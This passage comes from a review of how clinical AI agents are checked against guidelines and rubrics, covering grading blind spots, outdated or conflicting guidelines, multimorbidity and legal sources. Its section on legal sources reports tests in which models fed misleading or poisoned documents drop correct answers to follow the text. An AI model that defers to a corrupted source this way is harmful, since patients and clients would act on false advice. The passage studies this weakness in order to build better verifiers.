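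*Position* (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a smaller benchmark of clinicians' own questions, and found supporting passages in published guidelines for about 89% of its clinical criteria. For 28 criteria, it found a contradictory statement in the guidelines.

### What the rubrics miss

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still miss a dangerous error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions, and a second model, which didn't see the rubric, inserted one error into a copy of each answer. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. GPT-4.1 normally grades such answers, and Farrow and colleagues kept each benchmark's own rubric and grading settings.

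Clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the original answer and its faulty copy most often tied. The paired AUROC, which compares each answer only with its own faulty copy, was 0.599, meaning the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, the result was close to chance.

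The original answer won most of the time for only three of the 13 types. Rubrics did relatively well on errors their authors had anticipated, such as telling a patient with worrying symptoms to wait. They did badly on wrong doses and thresholds, although the clinicians agreed these matter. A rubric's author can't list every number a response might get wrong, or every unnecessary diagnosis it might add. *RubricRobustness* reports a similar pattern in HealthBench scores, which changed sharply when the meaning of sentences was reversed but much less when irrelevant material was added.

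Ties remained the most common result when Farrow and colleagues regraded some of the pairs with stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. Naming specific facts in the rubric works better. In a separate test with known right answers, they removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. On the hardest errors, the paired AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Detailed rubrics also narrowed the gap between weak and strong graders, which supports the idea that expert text can make up for knowledge a verifier lacks.

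Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add the 13 error types to the rubric. The grader then caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as inventions, especially recent ones. The second was to split each response into claims and search for evidence on each. On pairs that had tied, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original responses. Nobody had checked the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, and the true false-alarm rate is unknown.

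### Prose, rules and rubrics compared

| | Guideline prose | Executable rules | Expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever the guideline discusses, if the model applies it correctly | Only recommendations that someone has converted | Mainly facts that the authors anticipated |
| Expert labour | Little for each guideline | Checking every rule, and again after each update | New criteria for each case, or general ones that rely on the grader's knowledge |
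| Auditability | A rating for each step, often without a reason | The exact path and the facts behind it | A verdict on each criterion |
| Output | A rating that a calibrator can turn into a probability | An action, or yes or no | A share of the available points |

HealthBench's rubrics would be hard to use on a ward because physicians wrote each one for a conversation they had already seen. A hospital would need a rubric for every new patient before it could check the agent's decision. It could instead write one rubric for each disease, but general criteria perform worse. In Farrow and colleagues' tests, criteria shared across questions had a paired AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.61 for question-specific criteria.

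Neither rules nor rubrics directly give the probability that a response is right. A response with 90% of the points doesn't have a 90% chance of being right, because one missing point could be a style fault or a fatal overdose. But a hospital can measure the probability on labelled cases. In the second row of the MedDEx example, the rules and the agent agree on 87 cases, of which 83 are right, so the agent has a 95% chance of being right when they agree and a 0% chance when they disagree. These two values are calibrated for that set of cases, but they can't rank the 87 approved decisions, which all get 95%. A calibrator could rank them by combining the rule's verdict with GLEAN's score and the number of unknown facts.

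Some benchmarks already combine program checks with rubrics, much as Ghafouri combined a rule-based checker with LLM judges. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes PhysicianBench, which tests agents on 100 health-record cases from 21 specialties. A program checks what the agent changed in the record, and a rubric covers its reasoning and documentation. The agent has to pass both, so one that places an order for the wrong patient fails even if its note is well written.

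## When the guideline is incomplete, outdated or in dispute

A verifier that compares an agent's work with a guideline measures whether the agent followed it, but a hospital wants to know whether the decision is right for the patient. Decisions that follow the guideline are usually right, but some are wrong, and some that depart from it are right.

| Decision | Example | Verdict if the verifier checks only compliance |
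|---|---|---|
| Right and compliant | 20 mg of atorvastatin a day for someone at high risk of heart disease | Accepts it, correctly |
| Right but non-compliant | No pacemaker for a patient with a severe heart-rhythm disorder who is close to death from cancer | Rejects it, wrongly |
| Wrong but compliant | Routine aspirin for someone who has never had a heart attack or stroke, under a guideline from 2007 | Accepts it, wrongly |
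| Wrong and non-compliant | A thiazolidinedione, a type of diabetes drug, for a patient with heart failure | Rejects it, correctly |

*Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pacemaker. A heart rhythm guideline may recommend the device without accounting for a patient who has little time left to benefit from it.

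The aspirin decision became wrong because the advice changed. According to *Compliance with a WHO guideline for cardiovascular disease prevention*, the World Health Organization's 2007 guideline recommended aspirin for people without cardiovascular disease if their ten-year risk of it was at least 20%. Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues found in *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care* (2025) that newer guidelines strongly advise against routinely prescribing aspirin for this purpose. If an agent and its verifier both used the 2007 text, the verifier would approve the prescription.

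A verifier can judge perfectly whether decisions follow a guideline and still be mediocre at telling which ones are right. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 decisions follow the guideline and 72 of those are right, while 8 of the other 20 are right. A calibrator could correctly give the compliant decisions a 90% chance of being right and the others 40%. But the AUROC would be only 0.75, because the 8 compliant decisions that are wrong get the same score as the 72 that are right. GLEAN's ratings are finer than a yes or no, but its calibrator has the same problem whenever a right and a wrong decision fit the guideline equally well.

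The mismatch can also arise because a patient's symptoms are unusual. In the opening diverticulitis example, the physical examination lowered GLEAN's score although the diagnosis was right. The lower score was reasonable because an atypical finding is evidence against a diagnosis. But such a verifier will tend to give lower scores in cases with unusual symptoms, even when the agent has done everything properly.

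### How much rests on strong evidence

Some recommendations may be wrong from the start because the evidence for them is weak. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) examined 76 guidelines that the main European and American heart societies published between 2013 and 2024. Of their 10,923 recommendations, 14.1% were based on several randomised trials or one large one, and 46% on expert opinion. These shares were stable over the 12 years, and 16.2% of recommendations in the 2024 guidelines had solid trial evidence.

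A recommendation's firm wording is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. The societies classed 5,338 of these recommendations as strong, but only 1,535 recommendations of any class had the highest level of evidence, so at least 71% of the strong ones lacked it.

Cancer guidelines have stronger evidence behind them. *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation* reports that 30% of 1,823 recommendations from the European Society for Medical Oncology had the highest level of evidence. The share can be close to zero in areas where trials are difficult. *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* found top-level evidence for only one of the 208 recommendations in the 2025 European guideline on heart disease in pregnancy.

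Some recommendations are sound even though nobody would run a trial to test them, such as checking a patient's identity before a blood transfusion. But on average, departing from a recommendation based on expert opinion should count less against an agent than departing from one based on several large trials. Many guidelines print a grade beside each recommendation, and a verifier could use these grades to weight its ratings. GLEAN has no separate input for them, although the guideline text given to its judge may include them.

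Well-made guidelines also conflict with each other. Bredehorst and colleagues grouped recommendations from 26 guidelines on preventing heart disease into 124 clusters, each about one clinical question. The recommendations were consistent in only 44 clusters (35%), even though the reviewers rated 21 of the guidelines as very good in quality. Most of the inconsistencies were mild, but 11 clusters contained serious ones, on topics such as who should take statins and at what dose.

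The obvious response is to use several guidelines per case, which also has the best test results, since GLEAN did clearly better with three guidelines than with one. However, those guidelines all concerned the diagnosis the agent had named, and GLEAN was tested only on whether that diagnosis was right. When guidelines disagree about treatment, adding more may just mean that every decision breaches at least one.

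### How quickly recommendations go out of date

The most detailed recent figures on how long recommendations last come from NICE's COVID-19 guidelines, which staff checked continuously for new evidence. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations until NICE updated or withdrew them. The median lifespan was 739 days overall, 335 days for recommendations on drugs and 368 days for those on diagnosis.

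Recommendations based on quantitative studies had a median lifespan of 321 days, compared with 739 for those based on committee consensus. This is probably because researchers keep publishing new studies on questions they can test, while a consensus may stand because nobody has tested it. A recommendation's age alone therefore doesn't show whether it is well established or just untested.

COVID-19 was unusual because knowledge of the disease started from almost nothing. In more ordinary conditions, an earlier analysis put the median lifespan of whole NICE guidelines at 60 months. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* cites an estimate that 20% of recommendations become outdated within three years. The collection that GLEAN searches dates from 2023, so by that estimate about a fifth of its recommendations could be out of date by now, even if all were current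 then. This probably mattered little in GLEAN's tests, because guidance on the signs of pancreatitis changes much more slowly than guidance on which drugs to use.

Many guideline developers don't commit to an update schedule. Of 227 guidelines in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, only 78 had an update timeline set in advance.

Version dates would help, and there is some evidence that models use them. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, asked 21 language models which of two guideline texts was more trustworthy. When one was marked as an old version, the models chose the other 93% of the time. But the label made the choice easy, and both versions were in the prompt. A verifier that retrieves only the 2007 text has nothing to compare it with, so the search should exclude superseded versions. The tests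 also measured only which text the models chose, not how much version dates would improve a verifier's scores.

Updating guidelines faster would address the problem at its source. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for studies, extract the data, grade the evidence and draft recommendations, while experts check the work and make the final decision. On 12 clinical questions from NICE's eye guidelines, the system's recommendations agreed with NICE's 92% of the time. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including about 47 minutes of expert time.

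In a live test, the system helped experts update a ten-year-old recommendation on choosing lenses for cataract surgery. The new version was clinically acceptable to 66.7% of assessors, compared with 13.3% for the old one. Experts working without the system produced an update of similar quality but took much longer. The main benefit is therefore speed, which matters because hospitals may keep using an outdated recommendation until someone has time to revise it.

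GUIDE also tests referral to an expert, though in writing guidelines, not in verifying agents. Two agents screened each study independently, and an expert settled any disagreement. The agents disagreed on 22 articles, and the outcome matched NICE's original decision for 21 of them. But when both agents overlooked the same number in a study, no disagreement triggered a referral. All the remaining errors in data extraction were omissions of this kind. Referral based on disagreement therefore misses errors that the agents share, as a panel of similar judges does.

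### Several illnesses in one patient

More than half of people aged 65 or over in the UK have several long-term conditions, but most guidelines cover one disease at a time. Pretorius and colleagues examined 56 NICE guidelines published between 2013 and 2024. Only 11 explicitly mentioned multiple long-term conditions, and none had a section on them. The guidelines covered 30% of possible pairings of their main disease with another in the same organ system, and 7% of pairings with a disease in a different system.

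Guidelines can't realistically cover every combination of conditions. Sixty conditions make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, and many of those combinations are rare or need no special advice. But some gaps are dangerous. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) checked what would happen if doctors followed 12 NICE guidelines together. They found 133 potentially serious interactions between drugs in the diabetes guideline and drugs in that guideline or the others. The diabetes guideline mentioned two of them. The heart failure guideline discussed none of the 111 found for its own drugs. NICE has since replaced many of these guidelines, so the counts are dated, and "potentially serious" refers to the severity of the possible harm, not its likelihood. The low coverage that Pretorius and colleagues found suggests that the problem remains.

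Agents also struggle with patients who have several illnesses. Wu and Chen (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, had language models plan treatment for such patients. The best models addressed every clinical goal, but their advice was incomplete. Some models added unnecessary drugs, which created new interactions.

GLEAN would need changes to check such plans. It searches for guidelines on the agent's diagnosis, so it could approve a diabetes drug without retrieving the guideline on the patient's kidney disease. Its check against rival diagnoses wouldn't help, because those are alternatives to the agent's diagnosis, not other diseases the patient also has.

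Retrieving a guideline for every illness wouldn't be enough, because guidelines can conflict. Suppose a patient has diabetes, kidney disease and low blood pressure that causes symptoms. The kidney guideline recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers blood sugar and protects the kidneys, but another guideline rules it out because of the low blood pressure. If the agent prescribes the drug, the judge might rate the decision 0.9 against the kidney guideline and 0.1 against the other. If the agent withholds it, the ratings are reversed. Both decisions have an average rating of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1, so GLEAN would give them the same score.

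### Finding the conflicts automatically

This example comes from Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, who looked for contradictions in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors. A language model turned each recommendation into a condition-action rule, written C ⇒ A. A logic program then compared the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if

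- some possible patient meets both C₁ and C₂, and
- A₁ and A₂ are incompatible, such as recommending a drug and ruling it out.

After experts had corrected the rules, the program found 2,594 conflicting pairs. The two rules applied to exactly the same patients in only 37 pairs. In one of these, one guideline recommended continuing the drug in people on dialysis and another recommended stopping it. In 115 pairs, one rule's patients were a subset of the other's. The remaining 2,442 conflicts, or 94% (the abstract gives 90.6%), arose only in patients who happened to meet both rules' conditions.

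These counts overstate how much the guidelines are in dispute. One rule that forbids the drug in people with low blood pressure can clash with dozens of rules that recommend it, and each clash counts separately. Most clinicians would also treat the rule against the drug as an exception to the recommendation and withhold the drug. A logical conflict still matters, because a verifier may have retrieved only one of the two rules.

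Language models were poor at spotting such conflicts on their own. GPT-5 found 19% of the conflicts in a test set of 226 pairs of rules, with an F1 score of 0.298. The full pipeline, without human corrections, found 90%, with an F1 score of 0.861, even though about a fifth of its rules contained conversion errors. The comparison favours the pipeline somewhat, because Xie and Du built the test set from its output and then had experts correct it, so conflicts that the pipeline missed entirely might never have entered the test.

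Despite its title, the paper presents a system that detects conflicts, and leaves resolving them to future work. A verifier could still use the system to check whether any two rules that apply to a patient conflict and, if they do, send the case to a clinician with both rules attached. That would be more informative than a score of 0.5, which could also mean the evidence is weak. Xie and Du didn't test their system as part of a verifier.

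### When no guideline applies

Pretorius and colleagues found no specific NICE guideline for 20 of the 60 long-term conditions on their list, including Addison's disease and peptic ulcer. Other organisations may have guidelines for these conditions, but any collection of guidelines has gaps. GLEAN ranks the guidelines it has and keeps the best matches, so it will rate an agent against the closest one available even if that guideline is about something else.

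A verifier should be able to return "no applicable guideline". A hospital couldn't detect a missing guideline from GLEAN's probabilities alone. In the test with an empty guideline, they stayed fairly well calibrated even though GLEAN had lost most of its ability to judge. That test didn't include an explicit "no applicable guideline" verdict, but testing one would be fairly simple. Researchers could remove the relevant guideline from the collection for half of the patients and count how often the verifier returned that verdict for them.

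The verdict also needs to lead to some action. If that action is referral to a clinician, the clinician will mostly see patients with rare diseases or unusual combinations of conditions. A generalist may also have little guidance for treating these patients, so a hospital should send them to a specialist where it can.

### Legal sources

In medicine, the newest guideline is usually the right one for treating a patient today. Choosing the right source is harder in law because it also depends on the date of the events, the jurisdiction and the source's rank. A dispute about a contract signed in 2021 may depend on a statute that is no longer in force. A provision may bind courts in one country but have no effect in another, or a conflicting higher-ranking law may override it. A legal verifier that always applied the latest text would therefore reject some correct answers.

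In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can handle such relations. They took pairs of acts from EUR-Lex, the official database of European Union law, which records whether one act repeals, corrects or extends another. A language model turned these into 1,127 multiple-choice questions about the legal effect. Seven models answered them from memory, then with the real documents, and then with versions altered to point towards a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading. For comparison, the models also answered medical exam questions from MedQA with helpful and misleading background text.

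| Model | Law, from memory | Law, sound text | Law, misleading text | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, sound text | Medicine, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

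Accurate text helped far more in law than in medicine, where the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. Misleading text pushed most scores below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The models often abandoned a correct answer to follow the document.

In tests by Molfetta and colleagues, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law when the text was misleading. The paper concludes that models are more fragile in law, and its figures support this for the two gpt-oss models, which kept more than half of their medical answers right. But the failures in medicine are more worrying for a verifier based on clinical guidelines, because strong medical knowledge didn't reliably protect the models from a bad document.

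The larger models were not safer. In law, gpt-oss 120B had less than half the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B when the text was misleading, although it did much better with sound text. A model that uses documents well may be easier to mislead with them. The test is also harsh, because an act's legal effect depends on its wording, and a lawyer given only a false copy could make the same mistake. None of these models is at the 2026 frontier.

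The same weakness exists outside law. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that a corrupted guideline source can mislead a clinical model. A verifier that reads the same source as the agent offers little protection, because both will accept the same false statement.

A program could do some of this checking without a language model. EUR-Lex records repeals and extensions as structured links, so the program could look up whether an act was in force on the relevant date before a judge reads it, and compare the text with the official copy. These checks would catch invented provisions like those in the Polish examination, and many expired ones. Deciding whether a valid provision applies to the facts would still require legal judgment. Molfetta and colleagues tested models without such a lookup, so how much it would help is unknown.

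### Fields without written standards

Clinicians regularly have to make decisions without a protocol. In *Perspectives on multimorbidity care provision among public hospital-based healthcare workers*, staff in Malawi described national HIV guidelines as thorough on drug interactions, but found little guidance on combinations of other long-term diseases. They relied instead on experience, colleagues and online sources, so care varied.

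A verifier in such a field can still check facts that don't depend on a guideline, such as whether an agent opened the right record, reported a number correctly or placed the order it claims to have placed. These checks can catch serious mistakes, but they can't show whether an accurate and carefully documented decision was a good one.

If experts eventually learn which decisions were right, developers can also fit a calibrator to past runs, as researchers have done for coding agents. This method requires enough labelled cases but no written theory of good practice. It works badly where outcomes take years to appear or depend mostly on luck.

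The remaining option is to write a standard. A lack of trials needn't prevent this, since nearly half of the recommendations in the cardiology guidelines rest on expert opinion. Agreement among the experts matters more. A field could check for it with a small test, in which several experts independently judge the same 50 decisions before anyone drafts a protocol. Where they mostly agree, their reasons can become the first version of the standard. On disputed decisions, a protocol would only make the verifier enforce one side's opinion, and showing the clinician the disagreement would be more honest than giving a probability.
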